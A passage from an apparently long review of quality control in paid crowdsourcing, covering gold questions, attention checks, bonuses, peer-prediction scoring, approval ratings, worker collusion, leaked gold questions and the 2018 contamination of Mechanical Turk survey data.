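If each worker answers 100 questions, the rule gives about 10 gold questions, and the error is actually lowest at 9. Using 1 makes the error about 65% larger, and using 50 is about as bad. If workers also differ in how erratic they are, the best number rises to about 15.

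A requester needs fewer gold questions if it estimates the workers' biases and the true values together, much as the Dawid–Skene procedure does for categories, because every answer then helps to show how workers differ. If each worker gives ℓ answers and there are *n* real items and as many workers as items, the best number of gold questions is about ℓ/√*n*. For 100 answers per worker and 2,500 items, that is about 2.

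The saving in gold questions depends on modelling workers' errors correctly. When Liu and colleagues simulated workers with personal biases but analysed their answers with a model that assumed no bias, the joint method needed gold for nearly half of the questions and was still less accurate than measuring workers on gold alone.

Gold questions also reveal biases that workers share, which comparing workers with each other does not. Liu and colleagues had 155 students estimate the prices of 80 household items, and the students all tended to guess too low. The best number of gold questions for the price data was somewhat higher than the rule predicted, though using the rule's number reduced accuracy only slightly. For a set of American football forecasts, the rule predicted the best number well.

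The model behind the square-root rule doesn't cover yes-or-no questions, so the rule is only a rough guide for them. The rule is also meant for correcting honest workers' estimates. A requester who worries that workers will give up halfway through a job has another reason to spread gold questions throughout it.

### Whether checks improve work or send spammers elsewhere

A check could raise quality by catching bad work, making workers try harder or persuading spammers to choose another task. In *Is Quality Control Pointless?*, Krause, Hall and Caton concluded from an experiment that deterring spammers alone was enough, and that elaborate quality control was largely unnecessary.

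They recruited 269 workers through CrowdFlower for three tasks: rating how similar two words were, answering questions and translating text. Each worker met one of five conditions:

| Condition | Average quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| No quality control | 0.63 |
| Announcement of a quiz that never took place | 0.80 |
| Real quiz with an 80% pass mark | 0.79 |
| Real quiz, then automatic feedback on each answer | 0.78 |
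| Real quiz, then feedback from a person | 0.79 |

Two judges rated the quality of the answers without knowing which condition each came from. With no quality control, 42% of workers had an average rating below 0.6, compared with 5% across the other four conditions, and the bluff worked as well as the real checks.

This is good evidence that an announcement can matter, but not that it works by driving people away. Krause and colleagues didn't record who read the announcement and left, and the same averages would result if nobody left and the careless workers took more care. The experiment also doesn't rule out a modest benefit from real checks. With about 50 workers in each condition, a real quiz could have raised the average by 0.03 without the difference being distinguishable from chance.

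Other evidence suggests that spammers do move on. Eickhoff and de Vries sent workers to an outside website to complete a task and get a payment code. Some made up codes, reused old ones, or submitted nothing and said that no code had appeared. When these tricks failed, they went to another task. In large batches, new cheaters also arrived less often as the remaining work ran out, perhaps because they preferred jobs with plenty left to exploit. But adding gold questions to the relevance task removed only about a quarter of the cheaters, far fewer than the bluff seemed to remove. The two studies defined bad workers differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a check clearly doesn't always deter most spammers.

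There is also direct evidence that checks can change how hard people try. In one of the attention-check experiments described below, participants who failed a check had to retry it until they passed, and then answered much like everyone else. They were students who couldn't skip the check, whereas a spammer on Mechanical Turk could switch to another task in seconds.

Deterrence is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but nobody has shown that it is the main part. If it is, much of one requester's gain comes at the expense of other requesters, because the spammers stay on the platform and look for tasks without checks. The benefit would shrink if every requester made the same announcement. Krause and colleagues also expected workers to notice soon that the promised quiz never came.

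### Attention checks

Attitude questions have no correct answers, so survey researchers add questions whose instructions specify the answer. Kung and colleagues (2018) distinguish two types of these attention checks. An instructed-response item is short, such as "Please choose 'strongly agree' for this statement". An instructional manipulation check hides the instruction in a long block of text.

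Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, introduced a question whose correct answer was hidden in the instructions. Participants saw what looked like a question about which sports they played. The text above it told them to ignore the sports and click on the title. Of 213 participants at New York University, 46% failed.

Before the check, the same people had answered a question about buying a cold drink on a beach. Half read that the drink came from a fancy resort, and half read that it came from a run-down grocery store. The two versions differed by a few words. Earlier research had found that people would pay more for a drink from the resort.

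| Participants | Resort | Grocery store |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | $3.04 | $2.05 |
| Failed the check | $2.43 | $3.05 |

Those who passed showed the expected effect, even though they were a much smaller sample than the full group. The inattentive people who failed gave such scattered answers that any difference among them could have been chance, and including them made the effect disappear.

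Removing the people who failed would bias the study if they had read the question properly and didn't care where the drink came from. Oppenheimer and colleagues tested this by putting the check before the drink question for another 144 participants and making anyone who failed try again until they passed. Fifty people failed the first time. Once they had passed, they offered $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the store, much like those who passed first time ($2.96 and $2.02). Carelessness seems to explain the earlier group's answers better than a real difference in taste does.

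An attention check can alter the behaviour it is supposed to measure. *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, by Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, reports that these checks make people more attentive and more systematic in their reasoning on later tasks, but don't weaken some well-known effects of survey context on people's answers. A researcher still has to decide where to put the check, because one placed at the start may make respondents more careful than they would otherwise have been.

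The arithmetic is the same as for gold questions. A person clicking at random passes one five-option item 20% of the time and all three of three such items 0.8% of the time. Someone who pays attention but gets 5% of items wrong fails at least one of the three about 14% of the time, so a researcher who removes everyone who fails even one item will lose some good respondents.

The failure rate also depends on the setting. On a paper questionnaire, 28.7% of students with no particular interest in psychology failed Oppenheimer and colleagues' check, compared with 14.0% of similar students who had a supervisor in the room. A failure may therefore reflect how someone was working that day more than what kind of respondent they are.

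Passing an attention check shows only that the respondent followed one instruction, which AI programs can now do too. The respondent's other answers may still be false, since someone who reads every word can lie about their age to qualify for a study.

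## 2010–2016: Paying for honest answers and keeping reputations

A requester can use gold questions and attention checks to decide which workers to keep, but the next requester has to start again. Ipeirotis thought this explained much of the poor work on Mechanical Turk, and Giberson (2011) summarised the argument in *An Example of Ways Poorly Constructed Markets Can Fail*. Buyers who can't tell good work from bad offer a price that reflects the average quality. That is too little for good workers, so they leave, which lowers the average quality and then the price. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars.

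Suppose an hour of good work is worth $6 to requesters and an hour of bad work is worth $1, and good workers can earn $4 elsewhere. If half the workers are good, the average hour is worth $3.50. Requesters won't pay more than that, so the good workers leave, and the remaining work is worth $1 an hour. Good workers stay only if they make up at least 60% of all workers, which makes the average hour worth at least $4.

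In *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?* (2011), Ipeirotis argued that established requesters benefit from the lack of reputation. He imagined a market in which most workers are 80% accurate and a few are 99% accurate. Matching one of the best workers there takes a majority vote of 13 ordinary ones.

| Requester | Hourly wage | Workers needed | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
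| Established, knows who the best workers are | $4 | 1 | $4 |
| New, pays the going rate | $1 | 13 | $13 |
| New, matches the established requester's wage | $4 | 13 | $52 |

The established requester pays its best workers four times the going rate and still saves about 70%. If a new requester offers $4, ordinary workers apply too, and the requester can't tell them from the best ones.

The $52 figure assumes the newcomer never tests anyone. A test of 20 gold questions with a pass mark of 19 would admit 98% of the best workers and only 7% of the ordinary ones. But if one applicant in ten is among the best, finding each one takes about 200 test answers, and nearly 40% of those who pass will be ordinary. The established requester has already paid these costs.

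Amazon's partial remedy was the Masters qualification, which it gave to workers it considered good. Ipeirotis thought paying 20% more for these workers was a bargain, but he considered the qualification too crude to solve the problem. Amazon didn't disclose how it chose these workers, according to *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets* (Kingsley, Gray and Suri, 2015).

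### Higher pay and bonuses

Mason and Watts found that higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. The Penn Gazette described an experiment in which Watts and a colleague shuffled traffic-camera images taken two seconds apart and paid people to put them back in order. People on higher pay did more of the task, but a bonus for accuracy had no measurable effect. Those who were paid more also thought their work was worth more. One explanation is that workers judge fair pay by what they are offered, so the extra money didn't motivate them to take more care.

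Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that pay could improve quality on some tasks. They paid 1,000 workers a base of 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 inserted typos. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. Others got the extra $1 regardless. Both groups found about 1.3 more typos on average than workers offered only the base payment. The conditional bonus was cheaper, at an average total of $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50, because some workers didn't earn it.

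Ho and colleagues also promised some workers the basic payment if they found just one typo. Among workers not offered a bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. This suggests that workers normally fear having their work rejected, so even a fixed payment seems to them to depend on doing well. Higher fixed pay may therefore improve their work because they have more to lose. Ho and colleagues think earlier experiments missed this effect because the tasks were easy or the instructions made it clear how much work was enough. Several of the differences were only just statistically significant, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

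The effect of bonuses also depends on whether extra effort can improve the work. Ho and colleagues compared four tasks, using the time workers spent as a rough measure of effort.

| Task | Did workers who spent longer do better? | Did a $1 bonus help? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofread an article | Yes, 0.42 more typos per minute | Yes |
| Spot differences between images | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Yes |
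| Transcribe handwriting | No clear relationship | Little or no effect; accuracy was already 95.2% |
| Transcribe heavily accented speech | No clear relationship | No, although accuracy was only 75.4% |

If someone can't understand an accent, paying them more may not help. Ho and colleagues recommended first running a small trial at fixed pay to see whether people who take longer do better work.

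The size of the bonus matters too. In the proofreading task, a 5-cent bonus did not improve quality, while larger ones did, with diminishing returns. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, by Yin and colleagues, found that the size of a bonus made no difference by itself. But the study offered 4 to 32 cents on top of a 1-cent payment, so even the smallest bonus may have been enough to get workers' full effort. It also found that work improved when the bonus rose between two similar tasks and got worse when it fell.

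These experiments show that the same group of workers can produce better or worse work depending on how a requester pays them. They don't directly test the market-for-lemons argument, which is about good workers leaving, because they compared people who had already chosen to work on Mechanical Turk.

Ipeirotis objected to paying everyone above a quality threshold the same amount and dismissing everyone below it. Good workers then have no reason to exceed the threshold, and the requester loses people whose answers are still useful. He proposed paying the full price to workers who meet the standard and less to others, depending on how many workers of the same accuracy it would take to meet the standard together. If the standard is 99% accuracy, a worker who is right 80% of the time would get about one-thirteenth of the full price.

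### Paying workers to predict each other

To pay a bonus for quality, requesters need a way to measure it. If they don't know the right answers, they can compare workers' answers with each other, as the ESP game did by giving points for matching a partner. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, found that workers were most accurate when their pay depended on anticipating other workers' answers.

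But paying for agreement can reward people for hiding what they think. Suppose 90% of websites are suitable for children and workers are right 80% of the time. If a worker judges a site unsuitable, there is still a 62% chance that the next worker will say "suitable", because unsuitable sites are rare. A worker who wants to match should therefore say "suitable" too.

Peer prediction scores a worker by how their answers relate to other workers' answers when the truth is unknown. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005. It rewards answers that help to predict what others will say, as Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) explain in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. For the website example, it could work like this:

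1. The requester works out how workers' answers are related. If one worker says "unsuitable", there is a 38% chance that another will say the same. If the first says "suitable", the chance that the other says "unsuitable" is 22%.
2. The requester turns the first worker's answer into one of these two forecasts.
3. A second worker rates the same site, and the requester pays the first according to how accurate the forecast was.

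The payment follows a proper scoring rule, so people expect to earn the most when the forecast matches what they believe. One such rule pays 1 minus the square of the forecast's error. The worker who judged the site unsuitable expects to earn 0.763 for saying so and 0.735 for saying "suitable", so the honest answer has the higher expected payment even though the other worker will probably disagree.

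Honesty is a worker's best choice only if the other workers are honest. If everyone says "suitable" without looking, each worker earns about 0.95 per site, compared with an average of 0.81 when everyone is honest. The requester also has to know the probabilities in advance.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to stop workers from profiting by always giving the same answer. Their method uses several tasks, and Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe the scoring in a simple form:

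1. Give two workers at least three tasks between them, with at least one in common, and don't tell them which tasks will count towards which part of the score.
2. Add 1 point if they agree on a shared task.
3. Take a different task from each worker, and subtract 1 point if those two answers match.

Answers to different tasks should match only by chance, so the subtraction removes the agreement that workers would get without looking at the tasks.

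Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, half of which are "yes", and both workers answer honestly and are each right 80% of the time. On a shared task, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. On different tasks, they agree 50% of the time. Their expected score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

| How the two workers answer | Agreement on the same task | Agreement on different tasks | Expected score |
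|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly, each 80% accurate | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| At random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| By copying the same balanced source | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For questions with two possible answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that no worker can gain by changing strategy alone. They also proved that no other equilibrium pays workers more. But the proof assumes that workers' judgements are related only through the true answer, and that assumption fails when workers share a source. In the example, two people who copy the same source earn nearly three times as much as two honest workers.

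The source doesn't have to be accurate. Two workers could earn 0.50 by saying "yes" whenever an image's file name ends in an even digit, as long as half of the file names end that way.

A worker who copies alone has less to gain. If the source is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to those of honest workers, a copier paired with an honest worker can expect a payment of only 0.06. But each additional copier makes copying more profitable. Once about 21% of workers use the source, copying pays better than honest work, even before counting the time it saves. If the source is right 80% of the time, even the first copier can expect to earn as much as an honest worker.

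Shnayder and colleagues acknowledged that workers could earn more by coordinating on another source than by answering honestly. Gao and colleagues, who had raised this problem, suggested checking a random selection of answers against the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh had already considered such checks and thought that doing enough of them would waste a lot of effort. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "cheap signal" for an answer that takes almost no effort and that many workers can copy. To address the problem, it proposes discounting agreement that a language model's answers could explain.

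It is less clear how often paid workers would discover these strategies for themselves. Shnayder and colleagues reported mixed experimental results on whether workers settle on uninformative answers, but found the evidence of a problem compelling. The scores are also noisy. In the yes-or-no example, an honest pair loses a point on 16% of scored tasks by chance, so a requester has to average over many tasks before judging a worker.

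### Questions with more than two answers

Subtracting chance agreement can reward workers for giving vaguer answers when the possible answers are similar, as when two graders rate the same essays as poor, fair or good.

| First grader's rating | Second says poor | Second says fair | Second says good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Fair | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Good | 3 | 8 | 24 |

If they report these ratings honestly, they expect a score of 0.205. If they both agree to call every fair essay "poor", their expected score rises to 0.235, so they earn more while giving the requester less information.

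The correlated agreement mechanism, which Shnayder and colleagues introduced, fixes this by changing what counts as a match. For each pair of answers *i* and *j*, it compares how often the pair occurs on the same task with how often it would occur if the workers' answers were unrelated:

Δ<sub>ij</sub> = P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*)P(*j*)

A pair of ratings counts as a match if Δ<sub>ij</sub> is positive. The first grader rates 30% of the essays as poor and the second rates 35% as fair, so they would give this pair of ratings 10.5% of the time by chance. They actually give it 12% of the time, so "poor" and "fair" count as a match. As before, the requester adds a point for a match on the same essay and subtracts one for a match on different essays.

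Honest graders now also score 0.235, so they have nothing to gain by merging the two ratings. Under the mechanism's assumptions, no strategy beats honesty, though some can tie with it, as merging does here. A worker who ignores the essays has an expected score of 0.

This problem is common in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 ratings that students on 17 online courses gave each other's work. The simpler scoring method requires that seeing one rating makes every different rating less likely. This held for only about a third of the questions with three possible ratings, and for none of those with four or five.

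The requester needs to know only which pairs occur more often than chance, not their exact probabilities, and can estimate this from the answers if there are enough tasks. But two graders who copy one source with the same mix of ratings would still earn 0.455, almost twice as much as the honest pair.

### Approval ratings as a filter

Mechanical Turk already had a shared record of workers' performance, the approval rating. In *Reputation as a sufficient condition for data quality on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2014), Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti argued for relying on this rating. Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) gave workers questions from an IQ test and found that groups with high reputations performed better than groups with low ones. They also found that paying too much or too little hurt performance.

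In Eickhoff and de Vries's experiment, however, requiring a near-perfect rating barely reduced cheating. The rating shows only how often requesters approved someone's work, which depends on how carefully they checked it. Suppose every answer a spammer submits is worthless, but requesters reject only one in 25. The spammer will have a 96% rating and pass the usual 95% filter. *A panel for lemons?* (2019), based on five studies with 1,875 workers, warns that judging work too favourably can make ratings less informative and less effective at ensuring quality.

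### Wrongful rejection and Turkopticon

The same rating could hurt good workers when a requester made a mistake. In *How to be a bad boss on Mechanical Turk*, a requester named Seth admitted that faulty code had rejected the work of about 70% of roughly 1,000 workers. Seth hadn't checked the code and hadn't read the account's email during the four months the job ran. The inbox contained messages from hundreds of people whose honest work had been rejected.

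Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021) report in *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* that some requesters rejected whole batches of work because the results weren't what they expected, which lowered the ratings of good and bad workers alike. Suppose a worker has 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections, and a requester then rejects 60 of their answers at once. Their rating falls to 94.3%. With no further rejections, they need 140 more approvals to get back to 95%, or 4,940 more to reach 99%.

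Turkopticon's petition *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, which reached 1,000 signatures, asked Amazon to limit how many rejections could count against a worker when a requester rejected everything, for example to ten a day. With that limit, the worker would still lose the pay for all 60 tasks, but their rating would stay just above 99%. Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk* also complained of requesters who gave reasons for rejection as vague as "Wrong Answer".

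Turkopticon, a browser extension, began as a way for workers to protect themselves by rating requesters and reading each other's ratings. Silberman and Irani, in *Operating an employer reputation system* (2016), traced it to 2008, when workers were reporting low pay, slow payment, poor communication and arbitrary rejections. Amazon showed requesters a worker's approval rating, but didn't show workers how often a requester rejected work.

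Kingsley and colleagues argued that this imbalance was partly to blame for poor work on Mechanical Turk, rather than the quality of the workers. Without good information, people ended up with tasks that didn't suit them. Workers also had to search for their next task without pay. A worker who earns $6 an hour while doing tasks but spends 20 minutes of each hour looking for them earns $4 an hour overall. When Kingsley and colleagues posted a task that asked workers to mark their location on a map, almost half of the 4,856 responses came from people who had found it through an online forum.

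*Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2015) reports that a worker who took jobs only from well-rated requesters earned 40% more. In a second experiment, requesters with good reputations attracted work twice as fast, but its quality was the same. This is some evidence against the idea that good workers avoid bad requesters, because that should have lowered the quality of the work that badly rated requesters received.

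Turkopticon could warn workers about a requester, but it couldn't recover their lost pay or repair their ratings. Kingsley and colleagues pointed out that requesters could still reject work and block workers without anyone else's agreement.

### Why requesters approved doubtful work

Requesters also had reasons to approve work they suspected was bad. Rejecting a 5-cent answer saved 5 cents, but explaining the decision to an angry worker could take several minutes. Huynh and colleagues warned that mass rejection damaged a requester's reputation among workers, and bad reviews could make later jobs fill more slowly. Amazon's guidance also favoured approving honest mistakes. A requester could pay for a bad answer and leave it out of the results, but the approval would raise the worker's rating.

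This makes the approval rating less useful to everyone else. Reviews of requesters protect workers from unfair rejection, but they can also discourage fair rejections, because spammers can leave angry reviews too.

Many requesters also required workers to have completed a large number of approved tasks. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, found four posts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk blog that mentioned such a requirement, three with a threshold of 5,000 tasks and one with 10,000. Workers on one forum advised newcomers to focus on reaching these milestones rather than on pay for their first 1,000 tasks.

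Kummerfeld also cites a finding that 80% of the tasks available to new workers paid less than 10 cents. At that rate, a worker would earn less than $500 for their first 5,000 tasks, which would take 83 hours at a minute each. A careful worker with better options might give up before qualifying for the better-paid jobs, while someone who rushed through unchecked tasks would qualify sooner.

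## 2014–2020: Workers who share answers

The workers who told newcomers to chase approval milestones did so on forums that Amazon didn't run. Voting, peer prediction and gold questions all work best when workers can't discuss tasks with each other, so these conversations matter to a requester even if nobody means any harm.

### Who talks to whom

For *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (2016), Yin, Gray and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to help map their connections to each other. Each worker chose a nickname, swapped nicknames with workers they knew, and entered the ones they received to create links. The task attracted 10,354 people, perhaps nearly everyone active at the time. Only 13.4% had a link to another worker, but 59.1% said they regularly used a forum for workers.

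The forum figure matters more for quality control, because a worker can read a leaked answer without knowing who posted it. The links probably understate how many workers were in touch, since Yin and colleagues deliberately paid nothing extra for adding them.

Workers who were in touch with other workers mostly talked about which tasks to do. They had slightly higher approval ratings than the rest (98.6% against 97.4%) and were more likely to hold Amazon's Masters qualification. Yin and colleagues suggested that workers might also have shared answers, but their survey didn't measure this.

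For *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray, Suri and colleagues (2016) interviewed 118 crowdworkers in India. Much of the help they described is what a new employee would get from a colleague. One man learned from a childhood friend how to tag images and look up addresses in places he had never been. Friends signalled that good work had appeared by ringing each other and hanging up before the call connected, which was free. In one married couple, the wife took search queries and the husband took visual work. A mother of two had her sons help her sort search terms and adult content.

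Workers who learn from others which requesters pay, or what an instruction means, still use their own judgement, and often judge better, but workers who copy answers replace their judgement with someone else's. The couple fall in between, because each answer was still one person's independent opinion, though not always the account holder's. Advice about an ambiguous instruction is also hard to classify, because workers on a forum can spread a misreading as easily as the requester's intended meaning.

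Even friendly conversation among workers can damage a survey or experiment. Edlund, Lange and colleagues (2017), in *Participant Crosstalk*, searched three worker forums for discussion of studies that others had yet to take. Someone who has read about a hidden instruction in an attention check can pass the check without paying attention.

Gray and colleagues suggested dividing crowdwork into two streams, one open to groups and one that explicitly requires independent answers. This would give honest workers a clear rule but do little about dishonest ones, because a requester can't see whether someone is working alone.

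### Copied ratings

Copying is hard to study because workers have good reason not to admit it. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) uses a rare set of confessions, obtained from a large e-commerce company. The company had asked 123 people to rate products from 1 to 10, and 36 later admitted to colluding, in about six groups of 2 to 11 people. The data came from surveys with an unusual amount of collusion, so they don't show how common it is.

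The colluders wanted to get paid without doing the work, not to promote or attack a product. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues modelled groups in which one member rated the products and the others copied the ratings with small changes. The copying could still distort the results. For one product, two independent raters gave scores of 2 and 3, while three colluders all gave 5. The average of all five scores is 4.0, but it falls to 3.3 if the colluders count as one person.

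KhudaBukhsh and colleagues detected copying by looking for people with suspiciously similar tastes. They first subtracted each product's average rating, so that two people didn't look alike just because they both liked a popular product. They then compared what was left:

similarity = Σ *a*<sub>i</sub>*b*<sub>i</sub> / (√Σ *a*<sub>i</sub>² × √Σ *b*<sub>i</sub>²)

Here *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> are the amounts by which two raters differ from the average for product *i*. Suppose one rater differs by +2, −1, −3 and +2 on four products, and another by +2, −2, −2 and +2. Their similarity is 0.94. A third rater who differs by −1, +2, −1 and +1 has a similarity of 0.09 with the first. The method flagged any pair above 0.85 and replaced each group's ratings with one average rating.

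The method classified 93.5% of the raters correctly and found about 95% of the colluders. About one in seven of the people it flagged hadn't confessed, though some of them may have colluded. Before the correction, collusion had moved the average rating by at least 5.3% for half of the 20 products, and by 17.9% for the worst affected. After the correction, the median error was 0.7% and the largest was 2.9%.

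The method needs many ratings from each person, because two people can easily share a few opinions by chance. It is also much less suitable for questions with right answers. Two careful workers who transcribe the same receipts should agree on nearly all of them, and KhudaBukhsh and colleagues warned that their method might mistake such workers for colluders.

### Sabotage in an open contest

Saboteurs care what the result is, unlike most people who copy for money. In late 2011 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $50,000 to the first team to solve five puzzles made from shredded documents, with roughly 10,000 pieces in all. A team at the University of California, San Diego put the pieces on a shared online board where anyone could move them, and promised to split any winnings with helpers. The crowd solved the first three puzzles in four days.

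Attackers then signed up as helpers. By that time, 342 people had spent 38 hours and 39,299 moves on the fourth puzzle. One attacker undid most of their progress in 55 minutes with 416 moves, first scattering the assembled pieces and then piling them on top of each other. In a smaller attack, one person broke 88 correct links with 190 moves, and 16 people needed 628 moves to repair 86 of them.

The attackers later claimed to belong to a rival team and to have recruited a crowd of their own, but they were probably only two people using eight logins. The team they attacked could restore the board from backups, but it attracted no new helpers after the attacks, and the remaining helpers took about ten times as long to recover from setbacks. It finished sixth, which UC San Diego blamed partly on the sabotage.

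The shared board made this attack unusually powerful. A saboteur on an ordinary labelling job can add a wrong answer but can't erase other people's answers. To change a majority vote, the saboteur needs several accounts or accomplices.

### How gold questions leak

Gold questions should catch workers who copy bad answers, as long as the workers can't tell which questions are gold. Checco, Bates and Demartini described a weakness in this defence in *All That Glitters is Gold* (2018) and tested it further in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020). Gold questions are expensive, so a requester makes a small set and reuses it throughout a large job. Each worker sees a given gold question only once and notices nothing unusual, but workers who compare notes can discover that some questions keep coming up.

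A job the size of the one Checco and colleagues modelled has 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold questions. In this example, the requester wants three answers to each ordinary question, or 6,000 in total. Every worker starts with a quiz of ten gold questions, then works through pages of nine ordinary questions and one gold question each.

If every worker leaves after one page, the job needs 667 workers. Each sees 11 gold questions, so the 100 gold questions appear about 7,333 times in total.

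| Pages each worker completes | Workers needed | Appearances of each gold question | Appearances of each ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 73 | 3 |
| 3 | 222 | 29 | 3 |
| 9 | 74 | 14 | 3 |

Repetition sets gold questions apart from ordinary ones long before the job ends. After 50 workers have completed a page each, the average gold question has come up 5.5 times, while no ordinary question will come up more than three times in the whole job.

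To find out how much damage this could do, Checco and colleagues replayed the records of two real jobs in which workers classified sentences from political texts. They assumed all the workers pooled what they saw, answered carefully only when a question looked like gold, and guessed on the rest. Simulated workers had to get 70% of the gold questions right to stay in the job.

The first job had 336 workers and 29,594 answers, and 12.4% of its questions were gold, which is unusually high. Checco and colleagues also tried versions with fewer gold questions and fewer answers to each ordinary question. Average accuracy on gold questions stayed above 70% in every version. With few gold questions or few answers to each ordinary question, workers could finish in about a fifth of the original time once enough of them had taken part. In the second job, which had 230 workers and 4.3% gold questions,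 accuracy on gold questions fell by 4% and the time fell by about half.

A worker who saves four-fifths of the time on a page of ten questions answers about two properly, the gold question and one other, and guesses the rest. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the worker is right 85% of the time when trying. The worker then scores 85% on the gold questions but gets only about 54% of the ordinary ones right. A majority vote among three such workers, guessing independently, raises that to only 56%.

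The simulation assumed that every worker took part in the scheme. Checco and colleagues estimated that if only 10% did, those workers would learn too little during the job to save a noticeable amount of time. The leak is therefore more dangerous where most workers use the same forum or tool.

Checco and colleagues also ran a live test with 244 workers, who had to decide whether reviews of shoes and clothes mentioned a problem with size or fit. Some workers saw accurate markers showing which questions were gold, some saw unreliable markers, and some saw none. Workers with accurate markers spent more time on the marked questions but didn't neglect the others. After the first three pages, they answered 92.3% of the ordinary questions correctly, compared with 63.6% for workers without markers. Workers with unreliable markers performed much like those with none.

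Checco and colleagues suggested that workers with markers did better because they felt less stress about hidden checks. But workers in a pilot run had averaged 89.7% on the ordinary questions, so the group without markers may have just done badly. The workers with markers also knew that the requester had supplied them, so the experiment is a poor test of what people would do with a secret tool. It shows that people who can identify gold questions don't always exploit them, but not that a requester can rely on their restraint.

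### What each countermeasure costs

The obvious response is to make more gold questions. Suppose each worker in the 2,000-question job completes three pages and they all pool what they see. A quarter of the way through the job, they could identify about 94% of the gold questions they met if there were 100 in the set, but fewer than 20% if there were 320. But Checco and colleagues estimated that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a job, assuming that workers earned the minimum wage and a well-paid expert wrote the answers.

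Programmatic gold is cheaper because a requester can turn one confirmed item into several tests. But five altered listings for the same restaurant still share its name, so workers who compare notes may recognise that they are related. To prevent this, the requester would need to generate much more varied questions, which take time to design.

Gold questions stand out less when the requester asks for more answers to each ordinary question. But going from three answers to ten more than triples the ordinary answers the requester pays for, and Checco and colleagues thought the benefit was limited.

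Limits on how much each worker can do may make the leak worse. A requester might allow only one page per worker to stop a spammer from ruining a large part of the job, but every replacement has to take the quiz. The table shows that this exposes each gold question about 73 times, compared with 14 if workers stay for nine pages. Keeping good workers for longer therefore helps limit the leak, and they may improve with practice. However, the requester then depends on 74 people instead of 667, which is acceptable for receipts but a serious drawback if the job is meant to collect a range of opinions.

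A requester could also show the gold questions that workers have seen least, rather than choosing them at random. Checco and colleagues tested this on the first job, and it made almost no difference. It costs very little, but it only spreads the same number of appearances more evenly over the same small set of questions.

Retiring gold questions would help more, though Checco and colleagues didn't test it. If the requester retired each one after three appearances, it would come up no more often than an ordinary question. The job would then need about 2,444 gold questions if each worker completed one page, which is more than the number of ordinary questions, or about 469 if each completed nine.

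Most of those appearances are in the opening quiz, where workers already know they are being tested. If the requester kept a separate set of gold questions for the quiz, the hidden checks would need only about 222, however many pages each worker completed. Workers could still share the quiz answers, which would make the quiz a weaker test of skill, but the hidden questions would still show whether workers made an effort later.

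Finally, the requester could look for people who rush through the ordinary questions. This costs little money, but it would also catch honest workers who are fast.

### Why colluders look reliable

If gold questions fail, the requester can still compare workers' answers with each other. This can expose workers who guess independently, but it works much less well against workers who agree on what to answer.

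Suppose 30% of workers collude, all give the same answer to each question, and pass the gold questions. If the requester randomly assigns three workers to each question, colluders will be the majority on 21.6% of questions. On most of these, two colluders outvote one honest worker, and a system that scores workers by agreement counts the disagreement against the honest one.

On 2.7% of questions, all three answers come from colluders. A requester who can afford to check only the doubtful cases would check the questions where workers disagree, and would accept these unanimous answers without checking them.

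## 2018–2026: False locations and rented accounts

In the summer of 2018, many of the answers that researchers received through Mechanical Turk made no sense. Respondents contradicted themselves and wrote nonsense in text boxes, and well-established experiments produced odd results. That August, Max Hui Bai, a psychology graduate student at the University of Minnesota, asked a Facebook group whether anyone else had noticed a drop in quality. Researchers around the world replied that they had, according to The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018). Some researchers blamed bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically.

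*Data contamination on MTurk* (Ryan, 2018) examined 1,097 responses to an experiment about a fictional political candidate. Almost 70 came from the same map coordinates in Buffalo, New York. Of these respondents, 47 typed 30 into an empty box for their age, and 46 of the 47 said they were male. About two-thirds of the 47 wrote "good" when asked for comments. In a timed sorting task, 95.6% of the Buffalo group pressed keys too fast for their results to be usable, compared with 10.2% of respondents with unique coordinates.

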